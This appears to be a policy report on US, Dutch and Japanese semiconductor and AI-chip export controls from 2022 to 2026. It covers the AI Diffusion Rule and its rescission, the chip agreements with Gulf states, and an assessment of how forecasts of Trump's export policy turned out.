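The 2022 rule described its chip control as "unilateral" and said the control would be replaced if a multilateral regime adopted its own. That was unlikely to happen soon. Adding an item to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years even in good conditions, according to CSIS.

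Waiting for a smaller group also gave Chinese chipmakers time to buy equipment, because the plan was no secret. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan jointly refuse China advanced lithography machines. In early September 2022 it became public that the Commerce Department had sent letters restricting Nvidia's and AMD's best chips. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* reports that Chinese chipmakers were already buying equipment as fast as they could.

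Alan Estevez, who headed BIS, gave a second reason three weeks after the rule, in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). Allies had told Washington that it needed "skin in the game", and he called the American controls a "down payment". He said no ally had been surprised. Only American companies made the 11 or so kinds of tools on the new list, so no foreign competitor could immediately take the business, and he expected an agreement before one could appear.

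This was a reasonable but risky bet. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Dutch and Japanese companies had avoided competing with American toolmakers because developing rival products would cost billions of dollars. With American companies out of the Chinese market, that expense might have become worthwhile. The United States could then have lost sales in China and faced stronger competitors elsewhere, without slowing China much.

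### What the Netherlands and Japan agreed to control

Sullivan led talks with Dutch and Japanese officials in Washington in late January 2023. The Diplomat (2023) reported that the White House would not confirm a deal, and some officials told CSIS that it was an "understanding" with details still to settle. People who knew the terms said it covered advanced lithography and replacements for the American tools.

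All three governments kept quiet about their agreement, probably to limit Chinese retaliation. When Japan and the Netherlands announced their controls in March, neither named China or mentioned an agreement with the United States. China's ambassador to the Netherlands still told a newspaper that "China won't just swallow this", according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*.

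The Dutch had already kept extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines out of China. The new measure covered deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older technology that chipmakers can use to make finer circuits by printing a layer in several passes. Trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher announced it on March 8, 2023, and it took effect on September 1. The Dutch government called it "country-neutral" in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). Exporters need a license for any destination outside the European Union, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Netherlands to introduce supplemental export controls for advanced semiconductor production equipment* (2023). The government based the measure on an article of EU law that lets member states control unlisted goods for public security.

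Japan's controls began in July 2023 and were broader. They covered 23 types of equipment, including machines for lithography and for depositing, etching and cleaning layers of material. They too applied to all destinations. Japan used a 1949 foreign trade law, so neither partner needed new legislation.

The Dutch controls survived a change of government. A new coalition took office in July 2024, and its trade minister, Reinette Klever, soon extended the license requirement to more DUV equipment. Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) quotes her as saying that she had decided "for reasons of security". She added some measuring and inspection equipment from April 2025. Both steps were small, and they continued the existing policy more than they created a new one. ASML called the first a technical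 change and expected no financial effect, according to The Jordan Times' *Dutch match US export curbs on semiconductor machines*, and Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025) describes the second as covering very few technologies. Japan's controls were not tested in this way, because the Liberal Democratic Party governed throughout.

### Narrower rules, and machines already in China

The partners restricted sales of listed machines. The United States also restricted sales based on what a factory made and who owned it, and limited what Americans could do there. For example, an American company could not expect a license to sell even an ordinary tool to SMIC's 14-nanometer plant, but a Japanese company could sell the plant anything not on Japan's list.

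CSIS found that no ally had a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, or had publicly restricted Chinese AI and chip companies by name as the Entity List does. EU countries would have to use sanctions to do that, and Japan's list of restricted users covers only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. Willingness and enforcement mattered as well as legal powers, since both countries had shown that they could control unlisted machines when they wanted to.

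The allies generally had no control on services like the American rule on "U.S. persons". This gap matters most for machines that China already owns, many of which need a steady supply of spare parts and the supplier's engineers on site to adjust and repair them. The American rule cut off that help to advanced Chinese factories. Estevez said he wanted it to affect "people making decisions" and "people working the lines", rather than billing clerks.

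In *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (2025) argued that this undermined the whole arrangement. He said that advanced Chinese factories still received allied tools, components and servicing, and that the business was moving away from American firms. He wanted Washington to apply its own rules to foreign-made equipment until the allies matched them, ending an exemption that BIS had given aligned countries in December 2024. That might close the gap faster than persuasion, but it would replace an agreement between governments with American jurisdiction over allied companies. Ending servicing is also harder for an ally to accept than refusing new sales, because it would disable machines that the ally's companies had sold legally.

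### The Microsoft and G42 arrangement

While building these controls with allies, the Biden administration also bargained with a single buyer, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates, that had ties to Chinese technology firms. In April 2024 Microsoft announced it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and take a seat on its board. G42 would run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies signed a binding security agreement after consulting the US and Emirati governments.

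The October 2023 rule gave Washington leverage by making the Emirates subject to chip licensing. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), the administration reluctantly let Microsoft supply advanced AI technology on condition that G42 cut its ties with Chinese technology companies and engineers. The money in this deal went from the American company to the foreign one, and the US government received security promises in return.

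The G42 deal was therefore a bilateral commercial arrangement, though more restrictive than that name suggests. The Dutch and Japanese had changed their laws for every exporter, whereas under this deal G42 changed its own business, on terms that depended on continued checks on that one company. CEPA also credits the deal with inspiring the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025.

### Did the controls slow China or speed up substitution?

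China had been trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. It began its largest program in 2014 and has spent an estimated $150 billion of public money on it. But demand for Chinese chips was weak because Chinese companies preferred better foreign products. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls solved this problem for Beijing by making buyers afraid of losing their foreign suppliers, which gave them their own reason to try Chinese ones.

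Chinese toolmakers had about 10% to 15% of their home market before the controls. Their share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, above the government's target of 30%, and reached 40% in etching and thin-film deposition. The research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese AI chips would take half the domestic market in 2026. CSIS cited an estimate that Nvidia alone held 95% of AI chip sales in China in 2022.

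Market share can exaggerate the change, though. If foreign suppliers sell 95 chips and Chinese ones sell 5, the Chinese share is 5%. Cut the foreign sales to 20 and it becomes 20%, without a single extra Chinese chip:

5 ÷ (5 + 20) = 20%

Chinese production grew. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its own AI chips, and at least nine Chinese makers have passed 10,000 shipments or orders. But Alibaba's chip is supposed to be comparable to the weakened H20, and the gains in equipment probably came mostly from tools for older kinds of chips. It is hard to say how much of the growth would have happened anyway, given the earlier spending and government orders to buy Chinese.

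American toolmakers lost business. Direct US exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell 38%, from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. These figures exclude sales through third countries, and they measure American exporters' losses better than the effect on China.

The main evidence that the controls worked is what China still could not make. According to the same CSIS analysis that stresses substitution, controls on equipment did keep China from producing chips more advanced than 7 nanometers in the near term. Chinese chips met only about 30% of domestic demand in 2025, against a target of 70%. McGuire concluded that the controls were working, "but not well enough". The 9.8% fall in China's chip output in 2022 is weaker evidence because the rule came in October, too late to explain much of the year's decline.

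DeepSeek's success is weak evidence for or against the controls, because it reveals little about how Chinese developers would have fared if BIS had used its later, stricter test from the beginning. The company trained one model on A100s reportedly stockpiled before the 2022 rule, and R1 on H800s that were legal to export to China until late 2023. Its success does show how much China gained from advance warning and from a badly designed first test.

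The benefit of working with allies is clearest in lithography. Dutch and Japanese companies sold more than 99% of the world's main lithography machines in 2019, so the United States could not have cut off that supply by restricting its own exporters. CSIS estimated in 2023 that China's leading lithography company was more than 15 years behind them in the kinds of chips its machines could make. Chinese scientists have since reportedly built an EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers and second-hand parts, though using it to make chips reliably and in volume would be a further step. The 2023 understanding does not explain all of the delay, because the Dutch refusal to license EUV machines dates from 2019.

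## November 2024 to January 2025: the handover and its signals

Donald Trump defeated Vice President Kamala Harris on November 5, 2024, and took office on January 20, 2025. In December, the Biden administration restricted exports of memory chips and more chipmaking machines to China. In January, it made chip factories check their customers more closely and issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. Trump's administration kept the controls on China and the factory checks. In May 2025, it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, days before companies had to comply.

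Most analysts correctly expected Trump to rely less on allies than Harris would. Many also expected him to cut China off from more American technology and did not foresee that he would let Nvidia sell chips there in return for payment.

### What analysts expected of Harris and Trump

The forecasts differed on whether Washington would act alone or with allies, whether it would restrict particular companies or whole classes of goods, and whether it would trade controls away in negotiations. The Asia Group's *Harris vs. Trump Indo-Pacific Policies Summary* (2024), published two weeks before the election, covers all three. The firm expected Harris to keep Biden's "small yard, high fence" policy and coordinate controls on types of goods with Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. It expected Trump to impose or ease restrictions unilaterally, aim them at particular Chinese companies, and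 use them as leverage on other issues. In a March 2024 memo, the firm had written that he might withdraw restrictions to help trade negotiations.

Former officials mostly expected Trump to be tougher. *US-China tech war seen heating up*, a Reuters article (Freifeld, 2024), quoted Nazak Nikakhtar, who had worked at the Commerce Department under Trump and knew his advisers. She expected him to be "much more aggressive" toward China, extend the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies, refuse more licenses, and punish allies who did not follow. Bill Reinsch, a Commerce official under Bill Clinton, said Trump would take a "sledgehammer" to controls where Harris would use a "scalpel". Peter Harrell, a former Biden official, expected Harris to keep working with allies.

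Wilbur Ross, Trump's first commerce secretary, was more cautious. He told Reuters that the United States had to be tough on China but still depended on it for rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. He thought simply cutting China off would be "very dangerous".

*Crossed Wires?* (2024), from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank that works on US-European relations, described a choice between "derisking" (restricting a few critical technologies) and "decoupling" (cutting economic ties broadly). It associated Harris with derisking, and took Trump's proposed 60% tariff on all Chinese goods, together with Project 2025, as signs that he was committed to decoupling. Project 2025 was a set of plans that conservative groups had written for the next Republican president, though Trump had distanced himself from it. The paper also called Trump's views on China inconsistent,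 since he had tried to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok as president and then defended it as a candidate.

A day before the vote, Chatham House's *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024) argued that both candidates wanted American technological supremacy and that business interests would shape policy under either. Chatham House doubted that Trump could rally allies as well as Harris could. It made no forecast about specific chip controls.

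Chinese companies were less sure that Trump would be worse for them. In the Reuters article *China’s sanction-hit tech industry puzzles over impact of Trump, Harris presidencies*, Baptista and Roantree reviewed more than a dozen analyses by Chinese industry groups, think tanks and brokerages. Half described a Trump victory as bad in the short term because it was expected to bring more controls, while the rest were more mixed. Executives said his unpredictability could bring a reprieve as easily as new restrictions. An editorial on one electronics forum expressed hope that his quarrels with allies would lead Europe to let China import extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines.

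### December 2024: memory chips, machines and a list of exempt countries

On December 2, BIS announced its first rules since the election. They added 140 entities to the Entity List, mostly in China's chipmaking equipment industry, and controlled 24 more types of equipment and three types of software.

They also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the first time. Chipmakers stack this fast memory in layers beside an AI processor to keep the processor supplied with data. A Chinese company that could make a good processor would still need HBM to build a competitive AI chip. BIS made an exception for some HBM sent to packaging plants run by American or allied companies, which had to track what they received and returned, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024).

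The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had found that, despite the earlier equipment controls, Chinese companies were still buying foreign machines that American toolmakers could not have sold them. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) therefore created two new foreign direct product rules. One covered the most important machines going to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The other covered a wider range of machines going to certain companies on the Entity List.

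Suppose a company in Singapore builds an etching machine for one of those listed Chinese chipmakers. Like nearly every modern machine, it contains at least one chip. BIS considered American tools so common in chip factories that sellers should presume one of them was used to make that chip. The whole machine could therefore fall under US law and require a license, even if its maker had used no American technology directly. BIS made some allowance for backfill by reviewing an application case by case if a foreign product outside the controls could do the same job.

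A Dutch or Japanese company could usually sell the same machine without a US license, because BIS exempted a list of countries that belonged to multilateral export control groups and had their own legal power to control the machines. In exchange, the Netherlands and Japan were expected to announce related controls, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024).

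The exemption strengthened Washington's position in later talks because it could threaten to take a country off the list, whereas in 2023 it had mostly relied on persuasion. Biden's officials had designed the exemption to keep allies aligned. Trump inherited it, and Nikakhtar said he preferred "more of a stick".

China responded quickly by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. Four Chinese industry associations also urged their members to be cautious about buying American chips.

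Companies had to comply with most of the new controls by December 31, almost three weeks before the inauguration. The comment period ran until January 31, so the rule would already be in force when the Trump administration received many of the complaints about it.

The Asia Group expected the December package to be Biden's last major update, but another followed within six weeks. On December 12, the law firm Blank Rome (2024) noted reports that more rules could come before January 20.

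### January 2025: checking who is behind a chip design

A foundry is a factory that makes chips designed by other companies. It can measure the chips it makes, but it may not know who will end up using them. A Chinese company barred from ordering AI chips can have another firm place the order.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries and for the companies that package and test chips. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* describes this as a broader license requirement for both. The rule presumes that a processor made at roughly 16 nanometers or below is a restricted AI chip. The foundry can overcome this presumption if BIS trusts the designer, or if a trusted manufacturer or packaging company confirms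 that the finished chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor.

This shifted the burden of proof to the foundry, which now needed evidence that a chip was harmless before shipping it without a license. Previously, BIS had to show that the foundry knew or should have known about a suspicious customer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule on January 16, four days before Trump took office, and companies had to comply by the end of the month. In February, under the new administration, BIS corrected one of the rule's license requirements. This was an early sign that the rule would stay, since officials who planned to drop it would have had little reason to correct it.

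### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, announced on January 13, was much broader. It grew out of months of negotiation over chips for the Emirati company G42. Winter-Levy (2025) explains in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* that officials wanted to replace such one-off deals with standard terms that any country or company could meet. They were still worried about Chinese purchases through foreign subsidiaries and about remote access.

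The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to export the most powerful data-center chips, those in the top group of the October 2023 rule, to any country. It set different terms for three groups of countries.

| Tier | Countries | Terms for the most powerful chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand, plus 12 European countries: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland | No license needed if the buyer certifies that it will follow certain conditions |
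| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | License needed for large orders, with a presumption of approval up to a national cap and of denial above it |
| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | No change from the existing strict controls |

The location of a company's headquarters mattered as well as that of its data center. The German subsidiary of a Chinese or Indian company could not use the exception for German buyers.

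Each tier 2 country had a cap of 790 million in total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. Nvidia's H100 and H200 both score about 15,800, so the cap was equal to about 50,000 of them:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000

A government could double its cap by signing an arrangement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Every country in the tier had the same basic cap. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* noted that India would get the same allocation as the Solomon Islands, and predicted a "compliance nightmare".

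### Ways around the national caps

Small orders did not count toward a country's cap. A buyer in tier 2 could get up to about 1,700 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, without a license if the exporter notified BIS. The exemption was meant for universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses, which need far fewer chips than a developer training an advanced model.

Large cloud companies based in the United States or a tier 1 country could apply to become "universal validated end users". They could then build data centers in most of the world without a license for each one, but they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States or tier 1 countries and no more than 7% in any one tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. An American company with a million H100s, for example, would have to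 keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could put no more than 70,000 in the Emirates.

Companies from tier 2 could apply for a similar status in one country at a time. According to the law firm Steptoe, each could then buy the equivalent of up to 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025, rising to 270,000 in 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that these allocations were separate from the national ones. A company like G42 could therefore receive several times its country's allocation if it accepted American security conditions, which made the cap less strict than it looked.

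### Model weights and rented computing power

The rule also restricted some AI models for the first time. Training a model produces a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies the weights gets the benefit of the training without needing the chips used for it, and can send them anywhere immediately.

BIS required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which Steptoe estimated would cost about $70 million. No model had reached that threshold, according to Winter-Levy. BIS exempted models whose weights were publicly available, and the threshold would rise as those models improved. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, companies based in the United States or a tier 1 country could store restricted weights abroad, except in tier 3 countries, if their data centers met security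 standards. Foreign customers could still use the models over the internet.

BIS had left remote access to chips unrestricted in 2023, and the new rule partly closed that gap. A buyer using the exception for tier 1 had to certify that it would not rent customers based outside that tier enough computing power to train a restricted model. Smaller rentals remained possible.

### The fight over the rule

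Nvidia and Oracle, a software company that was building large data centers, lobbied hard against the rule. Oracle called it the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry. Both companies had sales at stake, but they also argued that if tier 2 countries could not easily buy American chips, they might buy Chinese ones and build their AI industries around Chinese technology.

Biden's officials replied that China could not yet supply them. Huawei did not appear to have built any data center outside China with its own advanced AI chips, and Chinese companies were still smuggling and stockpiling foreign ones. That was a strong answer in January 2025, but the caps ran until the end of 2027, and the answer would weaken as Chinese production grew.

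The diplomatic damage was more immediate. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were in tier 2, so the United States would have treated Poland much as it treated the Emirates. The cap made little practical difference to most of these countries, because they had no plans for data centers large enough to reach it. But being in the second tier was an insult to governments that considered themselves close allies.

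The rule had Republican supporters too. Matt Pottinger, who had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, defended its approach in a newspaper article with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. On January 2 the House committee on competition with China urged the administration to go ahead. Winter-Levy thought the framework resembled Trump's transactional style because it offered chips in exchange for concessions, but he found its future hard to predict. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), where he works, had made a firmer forecast in December that announcements on AI exports in Biden's last weeks would have "muted impact" because Trump's team would reconsider the policy.

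### Why issue rules in the last weeks?

An outgoing administration can change what happens if its successor does nothing. Under the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, worldwide controls would begin unless someone stopped them. Trump's officials would otherwise have had to design any such controls themselves. They also inherited a finished text that the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State had already argued over. A new team can take a year or more to produce one.

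Late rules on China can also be awkward to repeal, because a president who removes them may seem to be conceding to Beijing. This may be one reason Biden kept the December 2020 listing of SMIC, which was a month old when he took office.

This protection is limited because BIS can replace one regulation with another without prior public comment. Morgan Lewis noted in *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) that the December rules were also subject to the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel recent regulations by simple majorities with the president's signature. Congress did not use it against these rules.

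The AI Diffusion Rule took legal effect on January 13, but BIS did not require companies to comply until May 15, and some security conditions would not apply until January 2026. BIS explained that the requirements were new, covered the whole world and affected a fast-changing industry, so companies needed time to study them and comment. The delay was reasonable, especially since companies had complained in 2022 about complex rules that took effect almost immediately.

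The compliance date also gave Trump's administration 115 days to decide what to do, during which it could drop the rule without disrupting any business that already depended on it. Comments were due the same day, which gave opponents an official way to object and a deadline for their campaigns. An earlier compliance date would have forced companies to apply for validated status, and those that obtained it might have wanted to keep their advantage over competitors that had not.

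The controls with early compliance dates survived 2025, and the one with a late date did not. That fits this explanation, but the controls also differed in other important ways. The December controls were aimed at China, and the foundry rule mainly helped enforce existing controls on China. The AI Diffusion Rule put limits on sales to friendly countries, and powerful American companies opposed it. An earlier compliance date might have made the rule more disruptive to abandon, but BIS could still have announced at any time that it would not enforce it.

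### Signals from the campaign to the first day

By the end of 2025, Trump's administration had both tightened and loosened export controls. In April it required licenses for H20 exports to China. In May it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and made agreements on chips with Gulf states. Later in the year it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20, and then the much more powerful H200, to China in return for payment. In September BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but in November it suspended that extension for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

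Trump's campaign statements gave little indication of what he would do about chip exports. He promised to cancel Biden's executive order on AI safety and did so on his first day. His main proposal on China was a tariff, but a president who wants high tariffs on Chinese imports may still be willing to sell China chips. Project 2025 was a worse guide, because readers who took its hostility to China as Trump's own policy would have wrongly expected steadily tighter controls.

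Trump's appointments gave mixed signals about chip export policy. Marco Rubio, his secretary of state, and Mike Waltz, his national security adviser, were known for their hard line on China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, came from finance. David Sacks, a technology investor who became Trump's adviser on AI, later argued for selling American chips widely abroad.

Lobbying was more informative. Nvidia and Oracle had openly opposed the AI Diffusion Rule before it came out, and in April 2025 seven Republican senators asked Lutnick to withdraw it. But lobbying did not always succeed quickly, and Nvidia still faced the H20 license requirement that month.

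The regulatory docket, the public record of proposed and recent rules, helped predict what Biden's officials would do. For example, BIS created a special approval for foreign data centers in October 2024 and then built it into the AI Diffusion Rule. The docket was much less useful for predicting what Trump's officials would do, because they often acted through announcements and letters to companies, which need no proposed rule. Compliance dates were a good guide to timing. The May 15 deadline forced a decision on the AI Diffusion Rule, but the outcome could not be predicted from the date.

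On January 20, 2025, Trump signed the memorandum "America First Trade Policy". In it, he directed the secretaries of state and commerce to review the export control system and recommend how to keep the country's technological edge, close loopholes that let strategic technology reach rivals, and get foreign countries to comply. The memorandum did not itself change any chip rule. Its language suggested tighter controls, which was consistent with the H20 requirement and the extension of the Entity List but not with the later sales to China.

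A second memorandum that day asked agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect. The AI Diffusion Rule had formally taken effect a week earlier, so the request did not settle its future. Ten days later, Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) advised companies to start preparing, because the concerns behind the rule would "continue to motivate Trump Administration officials".

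Another signal came from Trump's first term, when he lifted the ban on ZTE during trade talks and spoke of reversing measures against Huawei.

| Signal | What it suggested | What happened by the end of 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign statements | Tougher on China, lighter AI regulation | He revoked the AI order, but his chip policy toward China went both ways | Misled on chips |
| Project 2025 | Broad separation from China | Trump approved some chip sales to China | Misled |
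| Appointments | A hard line from the security officials, more exports from the business figures | Both kinds of policy, with sales gaining ground | Mixed |
| Company lobbying | An end to the AI Diffusion Rule and more sales | Both happened, after an early setback on the H20 | Mostly right |
| Regulatory docket | More rules from Biden, little about Trump | More Biden rules came, while Trump's officials often acted without a proposed rule | Right only for Biden |
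| Compliance dates | A decision on the AI Diffusion Rule by May 15 | BIS announced its decision days before | Right on timing |
| First-day trade memorandum | Fewer loopholes and stricter enforcement | Some tightening, then suspensions and sales | Misled if read alone |
| First-term record | Controls as bargaining chips | BIS lifted or suspended controls during trade talks | Right |

### How the forecasts turned out

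Only the forecasts about Trump can be tested, since Harris lost. These are hard to score exactly because several forecasters made general predictions without giving dates.

| Forecaster | Expectation | Result by the end of 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Asia Group, March 2024 | Might withdraw controls to help trade talks | He did so more than once | Right |
| The Asia Group, October 2024 | Would act alone, target companies and bargain | He acted alone and bargained, but controlled the H20 as a type of chip | Mostly right |
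| Nikakhtar | More listed affiliates, more refusals, pressure on allies | BIS extended the list, then suspended the extension; chip sales to China later resumed | Partly right |
| Reinsch | Broad, blunt controls | Many decisions concerned one chip, company or country | Mostly wrong |
| Ross | Dependence on rare earths would make a cutoff dangerous | BIS dropped controls on chip design software after China resumed rare earth licensing | Right |
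| German Marshall Fund | Decoupling, though with inconsistent views on China | No decoupling in AI chips, and several reversals | Wrong on direction, right on inconsistency |
| Chatham House | Strong business influence, less ability to rally allies | Companies helped defeat the AI Diffusion Rule; no comparable new agreement with allies followed | Mostly right |
| Chinese executives | A reprieve as likely as more restrictions | Both happened | Right, but vague |
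| Carnegie Endowment | Little effect from late announcements on AI exports | BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule | Right |
| Gibson Dunn | Trump officials would share the concerns behind the rule | They kept the concern about China but dropped the rule | Misleading as advice |

Almost any policy would have fit the Chinese executives' forecast. The Asia Group's March memo was more useful because the firm named a condition, trade negotiations, under which controls might loosen. Ross was similarly useful because he identified something China could withhold, which readers could have watched for.

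Nikakhtar was right that officials wanted to reach the affiliates of listed companies, but she wrongly expected such measures to last once China could bargain over them. The former officials Reuters interviewed mainly predicted how hard Trump would push, and most said little about what he might accept in return for stopping. None of these forecasters expected Washington to take payment for letting Nvidia sell to China, perhaps understandably, since ECRA bars fees for export licenses.

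## 2025: the worldwide rule dropped and agreements with Gulf states

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. On May 15, in Abu Dhabi, Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates announced plans for one of the world's largest data center campuses. In November, Commerce approved sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to each of two companies, one Emirati and one Saudi. The first batch had reached the Emirates by May 2026, and in July BIS let selected buyers there import AI chips without licenses.

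### The announcement and the guidance

In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." According to Jenner & Block, BIS also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one. Nvidia, Oracle and several governments had made similar complaints.

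Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule. BIS planned to publish a formal rescission and, later, a replacement. The web version of its press release used the word "announced" for the rescission, while the PDF version used "initiated". Commerce later explained that it had only begun the process.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued three guidance documents the same day. *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), one of them, warned companies worldwide about Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The foreign direct product rule covers chips made with American tools, so BIS thought Huawei's suppliers had probably broken US law by making the Ascend chips without a license. General Prohibition 10 bars people from dealing in goods when they know of such a violation, and being aware of a high probability counts as knowing. A data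 center in Malaysia that installed Ascend chips could therefore face American penalties, and the warning would make it hard to claim ignorance.

A second document warned of the consequences of letting Chinese companies train or run AI models on American chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited some rentals of chips for this purpose. The third, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), described illegal schemes for obtaining chips.

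### A rule still on the books

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether Commerce should have sent the announcement to Congress. GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that it should have. Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO replied that a blanket order not to enforce a rule changes companies' obligations, so it is also a rule, and agencies must submit rules to Congress before they take effect. The law firm Pillsbury noted that BIS had not submitted the announcement or indicated that it would.

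GAO also found that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. BIS still did not enforce most of its worldwide license requirement. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to its office in another country. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moved that requirement into the worldwide one. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some exporters were unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied.

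The Bureau of Industry and Security took more than a year to settle whether chip exports to Chinese companies abroad still needed a license. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that they did, but let legitimate data centers keep using chips they already had. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that nobody knew how many chips had gone to Chinese companies abroad in the meantime.

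The January 2025 rule on chip factories may have lost much of its force in the same way. It requires a factory to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip, but this presumption matters only if shipping a restricted chip to the customer's country requires a license. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren argued that a shell company in a third country could again order chips for Huawei, as one had done from TSMC. Kessler had testified that supplying a Chinese front company would still be illegal. His testimony is compatible with Warren's point, since a factory that does not have to investigate its customer may never learn that the customer is a front. The Trump administration had kept the factory checks, then apparently weakened them by accident when it set aside a different rule.

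Some supporters of the rescission wanted the rule replaced soon. In July 2025, Republican congressman Alford (2025) told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that a quick replacement would give American companies a stable environment. A year later, Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status, with AI Chip Access Limited* (2026).

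### What the Emirates and the United States promised

The agreement's public text, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), is four short paragraphs long. The United States would help the Emirates develop a cluster of data centers with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, starting with 1 gigawatt. The project would have to meet American security standards. The two governments would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States and would set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress.

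According to the Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42, the Abu Dhabi company that had earlier made a security agreement with Microsoft, would build the campus, and American companies would operate the data centers. Only large American cloud companies and other approved providers could use the computing power, and both governments would tighten checks on their customers.

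Neither document sets a number of chips (per year or in total), an amount of Emirati investment, or a penalty for breaking the terms. A source told The National (2025) that approved Emirati companies would get "the chips they need", which leaves the quantity to later licensing decisions.

The clearest public description of the investment promise came more than a year later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), which says that the Emirates reaffirmed a commitment to make "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* puts the country's total commitment to the partnership at $1.4 trillion, but doesn't specify how much is for data centers or how much has already been spent. Investment in American data centers doesn't go to the US government as a license fee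 would, so it is easier to reconcile with ECRA's ban on such fees.

### Saudi plans and the November 2025 approvals

Saudi Arabia's main buyer is Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government. On November 19, 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Elon Musk also announced a 500-megawatt data center in partnership with Humain. Hours later, the Commerce Department approved far fewer chips, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026).

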